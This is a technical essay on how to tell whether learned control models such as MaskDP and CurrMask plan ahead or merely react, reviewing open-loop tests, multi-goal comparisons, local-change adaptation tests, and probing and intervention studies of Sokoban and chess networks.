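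On Quadruped run, the gap is large in the other direction, 17.825 against 12.926. But Goal-MLP is a weak baseline, partly because, unlike MaskDP, it doesn't receive the number of steps left. Suppose the recordings contain nearly the same state and goal twice, once with the goal 4 steps away, where the expert applied a torque of 0.8, and once with the goal 19 steps away, where the expert applied −0.2. A network trained on both to minimise squared error would output the average, 0.3, which suits neither case. If it also received the number of steps left, the same network could learn both torques, and it would still be a reactive policy.

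MaskDP also learns to reconstruct states, which probably teaches it more about how the body moves. This knowledge could improve its reactions as easily as its plans. A fairer baseline would match MaskDP's size and architecture, receive the number of steps left, and learn to predict states during training, but output only the next action. Nobody has published this comparison, so MaskDP's lead could come from any of these differences.

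### Acting without new observations

Open-loop execution is better evidence of planning, because actions fixed in advance can't be reactions to later states. New observations made almost no difference to MaskDP on four of the seven tasks. On Quadruped walk and both Cheetah tasks, it did as well in open loop as in closed loop, or slightly better. On Quadruped run, its open-loop distance was only 2 percent larger than its closed-loop distance, and 26 percent smaller than the distance for Goal-MLP, which receives every new state.

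On Walker run they made a large difference. Open-loop MaskDP ends up 10.242 from the goal, further than Goal-MLP (8.600) and much further than closed-loop MaskDP (6.233). It's tempting to conclude that MaskDP plans for the Quadruped but not for the Walker, but the two bodies differ in how they treat small mistakes. If an error of 0.01 grows by 20 percent at every step, as it might on a body that is tipping over, it reaches

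$$0.01\times1.2^{20}\approx0.38$$

after 20 steps. If it shrinks by 10 percent at every step, as it might on a body that settles back onto four legs, it falls to about 0.001. The same slightly wrong plan would fail on the first body and succeed on the second. So a poor open-loop score is weak evidence against planning.

A memorised gait could also explain a good open-loop score. A network could recognise from the start state where the body is in its stride, then output the next 20 actions of that stride whatever the goal is. The Walker could then pass close to many goals without using them, like the circling body in the earlier example.

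Walking with very little feedback is easier than it sounds. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint of a simulated body along a sine wave,

$$q_i(t)=a_i\sin(\theta_i(t)+\varphi_i)+b_i ,$$

where $q_i$ is the desired position of joint $i$, $a_i$ and $b_i$ set the size and centre of its swing, and $\varphi_i$ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one of two speeds, one for each half of the swing. The body's state doesn't appear in the formula, so a program can compute the whole movement in advance. With about a dozen parameters tuned for each task, these waves did about as well overall as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on five locomotion tasks. Two of the five bodies were a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper, which one would expect to need balance.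 The waves didn't match the best learned controllers, and performance dropped when random pushes disturbed the body.

This makes it plausible that MaskDP has memorised a gait but doesn't show that it has. Raffin and colleagues tuned their waves to earn reward, not to match a posture at a set time. They also used a small controller at each joint to turn desired positions into torques, and such controllers normally correct for the joint's actual position. Open-loop MaskDP outputs the torques directly, so it has no such correction.

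MaskDP's predicted states don't show whether it plans or reacts either. The network outputs the missing states and actions together in one pass, so it doesn't compute the action at step 15 from its finished prediction of the state at step 15. The two-pass method of Wen and colleagues does predict the state first and then compute the action from it. MaskDP's internal layers may or may not do something similar.

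A simple experiment could separate a memorised gait from a plan that depends on the goal. Start the body in the same state twice, and give the model goal $g$ the first time and a different goal $g'$ the second time. Then measure how close each run comes to $g$:

$$\text{benefit}=d(g\mid\text{aiming for }g')-d(g\mid\text{aiming for }g).$$

If the model plays back a gait and ignores the goal, the benefit is zero, even if both distances are small. A clearly positive benefit in open loop would mean the goal influenced a whole sequence of actions before the body moved. The published distances cover only runs towards the correct goal, so they aren't enough to calculate the benefit.

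### What do the later goals add?

Liu and colleagues report that "foresight" helps MaskDP in the multi-goal test. On all three bodies, the closed-loop model came closer to its goals when given them all at the start than when given them one at a time. They show this in a bar chart without exact figures.

This is weaker evidence of planning across goals than it first appears, because the late switch is a serious handicap. A model that receives one goal at a time gets the next only when the current goal's budget runs out, five steps after the recorded body reached that goal. If the program draws five different offsets uniformly between 12 and 59, the next goal is at most five steps after the current one in about 44 percent of cases. In those cases, the recorded body had reached the next goal by the time the model receives it. A fairer comparison would switch goals when the body reaches the current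 one or when that goal is due.

The first goal avoids this problem because models receive it at the start in both conditions. In the multi-goal test, it typically comes about 17 steps after the start, which is the middle of the range in the single-goal test, so the distances can be roughly compared. Goal-MLP receives one goal in both tests, so its change in distance roughly indicates how much easier the multi-goal test is for other reasons, such as its slightly longer budget. The table shows the change in distance from the single-goal test to the first goal of the multi-goal test.

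| Task | Goal-MLP | MaskDP, closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped run | −12% | −21% |
| Quadruped walk | −4% | −16% |
| Walker run | −12% | −35% |
| Walker walk | −6% | −33% |
| Walker stand | +5% | +2% |
| Cheetah run | −15% | −62% |
| Cheetah run backward | −20% | −54% |

MaskDP improves much more than Goal-MLP on most tasks, so the later goals seem to help it reach the first one. This is odd if the reason is planning. The smallest distance that any sequence of actions could achieve to the first goal,

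$$\min_{a_0,a_1,\dots} d_1(a_0,a_1,\dots),$$

doesn't depend on the second goal. A perfect planner would gain nothing at the first goal from receiving the others, and might even give up some accuracy there to prepare for the second. As explained earlier, later goals don't matter at all when each goal is a complete state and the body reaches it exactly and on time. MaskDP misses its goals, so it has some reason to prepare for the next one, but preparation should mainly improve the later distances.

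A simpler explanation is that the later goals are clues about the recorded movement. MaskDP was trained to fill gaps in recordings, and a state at step 25 narrows down what the body was doing at step 10, for example by showing how fast it was running. This would explain why the gain disappears on Walker stand, where the later goals resemble the first. The model would still be using future states to choose present actions, but it wouldn't have to work out those states because the tester supplied them.

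Hiding the later goals also gives the network an unfamiliar input, which could make its actions worse even if the content of those goals were useless. Even at the highest mask ratio, a 64-step training stretch kept about six items visible, which matches a start state with five goals, but a start state with one goal leaves only two. If the program shortens the sequence to end soon after the single goal, the share of visible items is about right, but the sequence is far shorter than any in training. The lack of a gain on Walker stand is slight evidence against this explanation, since the input pattern changes in the same way there. But standing may be easy enough that an unfamiliar input does little harm, and MaskDP's distance to the first goal on that task varies by 19 percent between seeds.

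Replacing the later goals could distinguish between these explanations. The test would keep the start and the first goal but take the other four goals from another recording of the same task, at the same offsets, so the number and position of the visible states would stay the same. If the wrong goals help as much as the right ones did, the input pattern explains the gain. If they help less or do harm, the model uses the content of the later goals, either as clues or to prepare.

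### A test that needs the second goal

A test for preparation needs a second goal that changes the best way of reaching the first. This can't happen if the first goal specifies a complete state, so it should specify only part of one.

In a hypothetical example, a body can walk forwards and turn, but can't walk backwards or sideways. Goal 1 specifies only a position, so the body may face either way when it arrives. Two 20-step routes lead there from the start. The body arrives facing left if it goes round the right-hand side, and facing right if it goes round the left. Goal 2 is 12 steps to the left of goal 1. Turning round takes 6 steps, and the body has 14 steps to get from goal 1 to goal 2.

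| Route to goal 1 | Steps from goal 1 to goal 2 | Within the budget of 14? |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand side, arriving facing left | 12 | Yes |
| Left-hand side, arriving facing right | 6 + 12 = 18 | No |

Both routes reach goal 1 perfectly and take the same time, so a score for goal 1 alone can't distinguish them. An agent that ignores goal 2 until it reaches goal 1 will be too late if it took the wrong route. To succeed reliably, the agent has to take goal 2 into account at the fork, 32 steps before reaching goal 2. The budget must be between 12 and 17 steps, because 18 would let every agent pass.

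The idea is older than trajectory models. *Object Handovers* (2020), a review for roboticists, uses the term "second-order planning" for handling an object in a way that suits the next task as well as the current one. People do this when they grasp an object awkwardly so they can hold it comfortably at the end of the movement, as *Human Visual Understanding for Cognition and Manipulation* (2019) describes. Robots often fail to plan this way. In *VaDar* (2026), for example, a policy trained only on its current subgoal puts a kettle on a tray where it blocks the mug that has to go there next.

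Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, ran experiments very close to this design. In one, a car moves forwards at a fixed speed through a small maze, and the agent controls only the steering. Each goal is a position that the car may reach at any angle, and if the car hits a wall, it stays stuck. They compared an agent that receives only its current goal with one that receives the next two.

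| Task | Current goal only | Next two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a hallway, success rate | 20% | 100% |
| Walking humanoid, success rate | 0% | 46% |
| Ball in a maze, success rate | 98% | 100% |
| Ball in a maze, steps to the final goal | 510 | 335 |

The agent with one goal scored exactly 20 percent in all 50 training runs, so it presumably reached one of the five test destinations each time. In the ball maze, both agents nearly always succeeded, but the agent with one goal entered corners too fast and bounced off the walls. A success rate measured with a generous time limit would not show that difference, which is why the 14-step budget matters.

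The agents that passed the two-goal test were reactive policies in the sense used here. At each step, a network took the current state and both goals and output one action. During training, it had learned to estimate future reward, and so which ways of reaching the first goal tend to lead to later reward. Passing the test therefore shows that the second goal influenced how the agent approached the first, but not that the agent worked out the steps in between.

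The choice of training recordings can make the test more informative. The recordings could include trips from the start to goal 1 by both routes, and separate trips from goal 1 to the left and to the right, but no trip that covers both legs. A model that only copies would then have no example of choosing a route to suit goal 2. As with other stitching tasks, a model might still have joined the separate trips during training.

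The test won't work on MaskDP without changes. The model shows or hides a whole state at once, so it would need a way to receive a position while the posture and velocities stay hidden. Of the three bodies, the Quadruped is the natural choice, because the Walker moves in a vertical plane and can't turn round, and the Cheetah can run backwards. The Quadruped's standard state would need a position added. The scoring also has to be stricter, because the closest-state distance gives full credit for visiting the goals in the wrong order.

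### Swapped goals and a goal-blind policy

An agent that always takes the right-hand route would pass the test above without using goal 2. The remedy is to run every case twice, with goal 2 on the left and then on the right, and everything else unchanged. Suppose that goal 2 has no influence on the route, and the agent arrives facing left with probability $p$. It passes the left-hand version with probability $p$ and the right-hand version with probability $1-p$, so its average success rate is 50 percent whatever its habit. It passes both versions with probability

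$$p(1-p)\le\tfrac14 .$$

With 20 such pairs, an agent of this kind would have less than a 0.4 percent chance of passing both versions in 11 or more of them.

*PACE-WM* (2026) uses a similar swap for single goals. In one test, it keeps a robot arm's state and past actions fixed and rotates the goal's direction by 90 or 180 degrees. If the new actions simply continue the earlier movement, they will suit at most one of these goals.

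The second control is a goal-blind policy, which is the same trained network with the goal removed. The zero-action control only identifies goals that need no movement, but a goal-blind Walker can still run well. The goal-blind score therefore shows how well a policy can do by moving competently without being given the goal.

*TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used both controls on an agent that hunts animals in Minecraft. With the correct goal, the agent succeeded 51 percent of the time. With an empty goal, it still succeeded 25 percent of the time, because any animal placed near it was a valid target. About half of the original score therefore didn't require a goal. With a mismatched goal, the rate fell to 13 percent, below the empty-goal rate, which shows that the agent was following the goals it received even when they were wrong.

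For a masked model, swapping goals is a cleaner control than removing them, because removing a goal changes the input pattern and swapping does not. The foresight comparison has the same problem with changed input patterns. Training the model on some inputs without goals would make the goal-blind version fairer.

A model can receive later goals without using them. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a robot controller in which one part sends a plan with target positions to another part that moves the arm. Erasing every target position caused no drop in success. A first attempt to make the arm depend on the targets led the controller to rely on them so heavily that it made too little use of its camera, and success fell to 15 percent. So after swapping a goal, the tester has to check that the body reaches the new one, not just that its actions change.

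### Search, recordings and cloning on the same episodes

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same episodes, from PushT and Metaworld's robot-arm tasks, to compare methods that differ in how much they plan. The goals came from 30 steps later in a recording, and every method fixed all 30 actions in advance.

The standard planner searches with a latent world model, starting from random actions. Another version starts from action sequences in recordings whose start and end resemble the agent's own. Two methods don't use a world model. One averages the 30 most similar recorded sequences, and the other is a small network trained by behaviour cloning to output all 30 actions. The table gives the number of successes, with two figures where Jia and colleagues tested two world models.

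| Method | PushT, of 96 | Metaworld, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Search from random actions | 62 and 68 | – |
| Search starting from recorded actions | 80 and 79 | 100 and 102 |
| Recorded actions that the world model ranks best | 62 and 62 | 84 and 87 |
| Average of 30 recorded sequences | 44 | 127 |
| Cloned policy | 41 | 128 |

On PushT, search scores almost twice as high as cloning. But the cloned policy receives only the disc's current state and its state at the goal, so it has no information about where the block is, while the planners receive images that show it. As with Goal-MLP, part of the gap may come from what the baseline lacks rather than from planning.

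The cloned policy has the same handicap on Metaworld, and there it beats the search and ties with the average. It solved 128 of 168 tasks from the arm's current and final state, without knowing the object's position. A small network that maps a start and a goal directly to 30 actions can therefore do well on a goal-reaching test in open loop. MaskDP's open-loop run has the same form, so its scores are weaker evidence of planning. Receiving the hand's exact target partly explains the policy's success, because success required both the hand and the object to end within 5 centimetres of their targets.

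The Metaworld result doesn't mean that planning is useless for robot arms. Jia and colleagues checked why the search failed by scoring a known solution $\bar a$ with the planner's own cost $c$. If

$$c(\bar a)<\min_{a\in\mathcal C}c(a),$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of candidates that the planner tried, then the planner would have preferred the solution but never found it. This was the case in 52 of 62 failures on PushT and in none of 152 on an earlier set of Metaworld tasks. On Metaworld, the world model predicted that bad plans would end closer to the goal than the known solution. When Jia and colleagues applied the same cost to real outcomes for one of the models, it separated successes from failures well, so the predictions were at fault. With a different world model and a more elaborate search, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPlanner*, found that planning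 clearly beat behaviour cloning on a standard manipulation task.

The most direct evidence of planning in Jia and colleagues' work comes from damaging the world model. They stored the numbers in its predictor with less and less precision and left the rest of the system unchanged. On 96 new PushT episodes, one model's search from recorded actions succeeded 86 times at full precision, 44 times at 5 bits, 6 times at 4 bits and never at 3 bits. The average of recorded sequences, which doesn't use the predictor, succeeded 53 times at every precision. The search therefore depended on predictions of later states. The same experiment is harder to run on MaskDP because a single network produces both its states and its actions, so damaging its state predictions would probably damage its actions too.

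## What other evidence could tell a planner from a reactive policy?

Jia and colleagues damaged the world model, which is hard to do with MaskDP because it has no separate predictor. Two other kinds of evidence require neither a separate predictor nor the distance to a goal. A tester can change one part of the environment and check whether behaviour far from the change adjusts immediately, or look for a plan inside the network and alter it.

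### Changing one corner of the environment

A shopper who plans stops driving to a supermarket after hearing that it has closed, while one who acts from habit may make a few wasted trips first. Neuroscientists use such differences to distinguish deliberate choices from habitual ones in people and animals. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei et al., 2020) applies the same idea to artificial agents in a test called local change adaptation (LoCA).

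The agent moves through a space with an exit at each end, T1 and T2. Leaving by T2 always earns a reward of 2. Leaving by T1 earns 4 at first and 1 later. Training has three phases:

1. The agent trains with a reward of 4 at T1, starting from all over the space, until it stops improving.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode close to T1, behind a one-way boundary, so it experiences the new reward but never visits the rest of the space.
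3. The reward at T1 stays at 1, and the agent again trains on the whole space.

The drop changes the best action almost everywhere. In the simplest version, the space is a grid of 25 by 4 squares, and a reward loses 3 percent of its value for each step it takes to reach. An agent $d_1$ steps from T1 and $d_2$ steps from T2 should at first choose T1 if $4\times0.97^{d_1}>2\times0.97^{d_2}$, which means

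$$d_1-d_2<\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.97)}\approx22.8 .$$

T1 is therefore the better exit unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. After the change, the same rule applies with the exits' roles reversed. An agent that plans with an up-to-date model should head for T2 from the start of phase 3, even though everything it has learned since phase 1 is about the area around T1.

To measure this, van Seijen and colleagues pause training at intervals during phase 3, start the agent about halfway between the exits and record the fraction $f_i$ of episodes in which it reaches T2 in time. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls,

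$$\text{regret}=\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that adapts at once has a regret of zero. The table gives regrets in thousands of training steps, first for agents that learn the changed task from scratch and then for agents that have gone through phases 1 and 2.

| Task and agent | From scratch | After phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
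| Grid, accurate model and full planning | 7.3 | 0 |
| Grid, the same with irrelevant information in the state | 33.0 | 0 |
| Grid, Sarsa (no model) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Grid, model that predicts one step | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Grid, model that predicts five steps at once | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Mountain Car, Sarsa | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Mountain Car, MuZero at its best setting | 15.2 | 2.2 |

Sarsa learns the value of each action without a model. From scratch, it learns about as fast as the planner whose state includes irrelevant information, but after phases 1 and 2 the planner adapts much faster. MuZero, which searches with a learned model, adapts at a speed between the two. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered cart has to climb a hill, MuZero learns more slowly than Sarsa from scratch but adapts much faster, though not immediately.

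The five-step model failed because it learned where the agent would end up after five steps if it kept behaving as it did in phase 1. Those predictions are of little use once the agent should behave differently. A masked trajectory model also learns from long stretches of recorded behaviour, so the futures it fills in could have the same fault.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, replaced the regret with a yes-or-no criterion. They call an agent adaptive if its average reward comes close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2. How fast an agent improves in phase 3 is poor evidence of planning, because it is training on the whole task again and almost any agent can improve. Ranking agents by raw reward would also be misleading. In one of their grid experiments, Sarsa earned more in phase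 2 than two agents with models, because it kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while those two mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

The researchers then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn world models from images, on a two-jointed arm with two targets. Both failed in phase 2. When DreamerV2 kept its old experience as training data, its model continued to overestimate the reward at T1. When they cleared the old data, the model learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

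These failures don't show that the agents can't plan. PlaNet chooses actions by searching with its model, so it can choose badly when the model is wrong. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) got PlaNet and Dreamer to adapt by using separate models for different parts of the space, which suggests the problem was in how the models learned.

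Passing LoCA is also limited evidence. One of the agents that passed in Wan and colleagues' experiments looks only one step ahead when it acts. Between actions, it uses its model to update stored values across the grid, so it has done most of its looking ahead before it makes a decision. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes LoCA as an analytical tool for one capability, applying new information to places the agent hasn't visited recently.

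### Can a frozen model take the test?

LoCA can't be used in its original form to test MaskDP and CurrMask. Their goal tests use no reward, and their weights stay fixed after training, so they couldn't learn anything in phase 2. A tester could train either model further on a few recordings from the altered area and then start it far from that area. But as with PlaNet, a failure might come from the extra training rather than an inability to plan.

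The alternative is to put the change into the model's input. Suppose that a maze has a short route through a door and a long route around it, and that one number in the state shows whether the door is open. The recordings include bodies passing through the open door, turning back from the closed door, and walking the long route. In the test, the body starts 40 steps from the closed door, and no recording with the door closed starts from that position. A model that takes the door into account should set off along the long route, while a policy that has only learned what to do beside a closed door will walk up to it first. A pass wouldn't prove that the model worked out the route during the test, because it might have joined the pieces during training, as with stitching.

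A frozen latent world model is easier to test because the tester can change the planner's cost function to penalize entering one area, and the search takes the penalty into account at the next decision.

### Reading future moves from a network

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity to predict something, such as the agent's move ten steps later. Researchers train the probe after they have trained the network, and they leave the network's weights unchanged.

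In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained probes on a Sokoban agent whose network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers are the four directions and "never". Each probe computes a weighted sum of one layer's 32 numbers for each of the five answers, so it has only 160 weights. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions came to match its later behaviour more closely.

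A probe can succeed even when there is no plan. A reactive policy $\pi$ picks $a_t=\pi(s_t,g)$, and if nothing is random, the simulator $f$ then determines the next state. The next action is therefore

$$a_{t+1}=\pi\bigl(f(s_t,\pi(s_t,g)),\,g\bigr),$$

which depends only on the current state and goal. The same is true of every later action. Any network that preserves its input therefore contains enough information to predict all its future actions, and a powerful enough probe could learn to do so. The probe would then be working out the future, not the network.

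For a walking body, even a linear probe might manage this. Suppose that a joint's torque follows a steady wave, $A\sin\theta$. When the phase has advanced by $\varphi$, the torque is

$$A\sin(\theta+\varphi)=(A\cos\varphi)\sin\theta+(A\sin\varphi)\cos\theta ,$$

a weighted sum of two numbers that describe the present phase. A probe could read the torque 5 or 50 steps ahead from a network that represents only where the body is in its stride.

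A study of diffusion planners for cars shows how much results can depend on the type of probe. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026) had one planner, Alpamayo, generate 16 trajectories for each scene. After the first round of noise removal, a linear probe predicted which of two trajectories would end up closer to the recorded drive. It was right 59 percent of the time with four cameras and 65 percent with one, against 50 percent for guessing. With four cameras, using the probe to choose a trajectory reduced the average error from 1.98 metres to 1.72. But a more flexible probe achieved 1.73 metres using only the initial noise, while a linear probe on the same noise did no better than a random choice.

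Researchers can therefore train the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network as a control. The untrained network is needed because, in the easier settings of *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), an untrained transformer already had nearly the same structure as a trained one. Researchers can also vary the probe's size. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a two-layer probe correctly identified a language model's next move in a navigation task 66 percent of the time, and a four-layer probe did worse. If the probe had been solving the task itself, the larger one should have done better.

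### Altering the plan

A probe that passes these controls still shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. An *intervention* tests whether the network uses it by changing the internal activity and checking whether the agent's actions change to match.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did both on an agent of the same design. For each probe, they made the smallest change to the network's activity that raised the probe's reading for a chosen answer to a set level. The F1 score in the table measures how well the probe predicts, and 100 is perfect.

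| What the probe reads | Prediction (F1) | Actions that changed as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts fairly well, but changing its reading almost never changes what the agent does. Its predictions alone would have suggested that the agent used this information to plan. Only the box-direction probe has a strong effect, and it predicts box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. Many of the failed interventions on it would have left a box stuck, so the last column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

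Bush and colleagues intervened on levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights $w_k$ for an answer $k$ to the activity $g$ at a square,

$$g'=g+w_k ,$$

using "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 percent. The random results varied widely, so this control is rather rough, but the gap is large.

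Differences in the levels probably explain much of the gap between Bush and colleagues' success in redirecting the agent's own path and the 7.1 percent in the table. Bush and colleagues built their levels so that the choice of path mattered, while Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels, where the agent is often pushing a box and the plan for the box determines how the agent moves.

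An intervention is better evidence of planning when it alters a later move than when it alters the next one. Every policy must represent its next action somewhere, and changing that representation will change what the policy does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports its highest success rates, about 99 percent, for interventions on parts of the network that represent only the next action. The same interventions could have worked just as well on a reactive policy.

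Their stronger evidence concerns how the network builds a route. They found that certain channels, called path channels here, directly represent future moves, with one number for each square of the board. Intervening on these channels affected behaviour more than intervening with the probes, which had also given weight to activity that only accompanied the plan. When the researchers erased what 59 of the path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels the agent solved dropped by 57.6 percent. Erasing the same information from the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent.

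The network's weights extend a route forwards from each box and backwards from each target. When a route hits a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, which lets another route form. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

### Later moves in a chess network

The chess program Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so it picked each move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

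They mainly used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the position that affected the best move, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activity at one square from the altered run into the original run. The most revealing square was the destination of the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching it in a middle layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Excluding the altered square and the destinations of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50 percent to 37 percent. So the network used information stored at the destination of a later move to choose its current move.

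A probe also identified the third move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to matter, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, though this depends heavily on the position.

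### What CurrMask's attention maps show

Attention weights determine how much each position in a sequence draws on every other position. Tang and colleagues present maps of these weights as evidence that CurrMask captures long-range structure. They averaged the first decoder layer's weights over ten validation trajectories and combined the layer's four sets of weights into one map. When the model continues a prompt, CurrMask's map shows more weight on the visible items at the start than the map for a model trained with random masking.

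The maps show which inputs the layer weights heavily, but they do not show that the model forms a plan. Each map covers 32 items, or 16 time steps, which is shorter than the 20-step gap between goals in the CurrMask test. A later layer can also leave information from an earlier one unused.

A map of the first layer of CurrMask's two-layer decoder also can't show whether a predicted state at step 10 influences the action at step 0. The masked states and actions enter the decoder as identical placeholders with position labels, so during the first layer they don't yet contain anything about the particular trajectory. Any such influence has to pass from the step 10 position to the step 0 position in the second layer.

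Jenner and colleagues also started from attention maps, but then intervened. In one set of attention weights, they noticed that the destination of the first move often drew heavily on the destination of the third. When they set that single weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move dropped by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights in the set together had much less effect.

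A tester could do something similar with MaskDP or CurrMask by running the model from the same start towards two goals. The tester would then replace the second decoder layer's activity at the hidden later states in one run with the activity from the other, leaving the visible states alone. If the first action shifts towards the other run's first action, the predicted states influence it. If the first action doesn't change, the model might still have a plan elsewhere, for example in the encoder.

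Work on other networks comes close to such a test. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) found internal features that represent which squares of a maze connect, and changed the networks' behaviour by altering those features. This does not quite replace the test, because a network can use a map of the maze without working out a route before it moves.

### Does the mechanism matter?

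One reply is that if a system behaves as a planner would in every new situation, it doesn't matter how it does so. Van Seijen and colleagues designed LoCA to work on any reinforcement learning agent, whatever happens inside it, and point out that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour. This view has practical appeal because testers can often run a system without access to its weights, and an action has the same consequences whether it comes from a search or from stored values.

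Mechanisms are also hard to classify. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan in the Sokoban agent but concluded, with low confidence, that there was no sign it compared the values of several complete plans. In 2025, they found that competing routes suppress each other until one dominates. Whether this counts as search depends on how search is defined. Finding a planning mechanism also doesn't establish how a system will behave. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override look-ahead in a chess network.

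Behavioural tests can't cover every situation, and two mechanisms can agree on all the tested ones. The Sokoban agent, for example, usually takes the shorter of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity in its path channels doesn't reflect the length of a route. The network extends every route a few squares at a time, and the agent tends to take the first one that connects a box to a target, which is usually the shorter one. They used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. Without this evidence, the natural explanation would be that the agent had learned to value short routes more, since each step reduced its reward by 0.1 in training. Ordinary levels would probably not have revealed the difference, because both explanations predict the same choice there.
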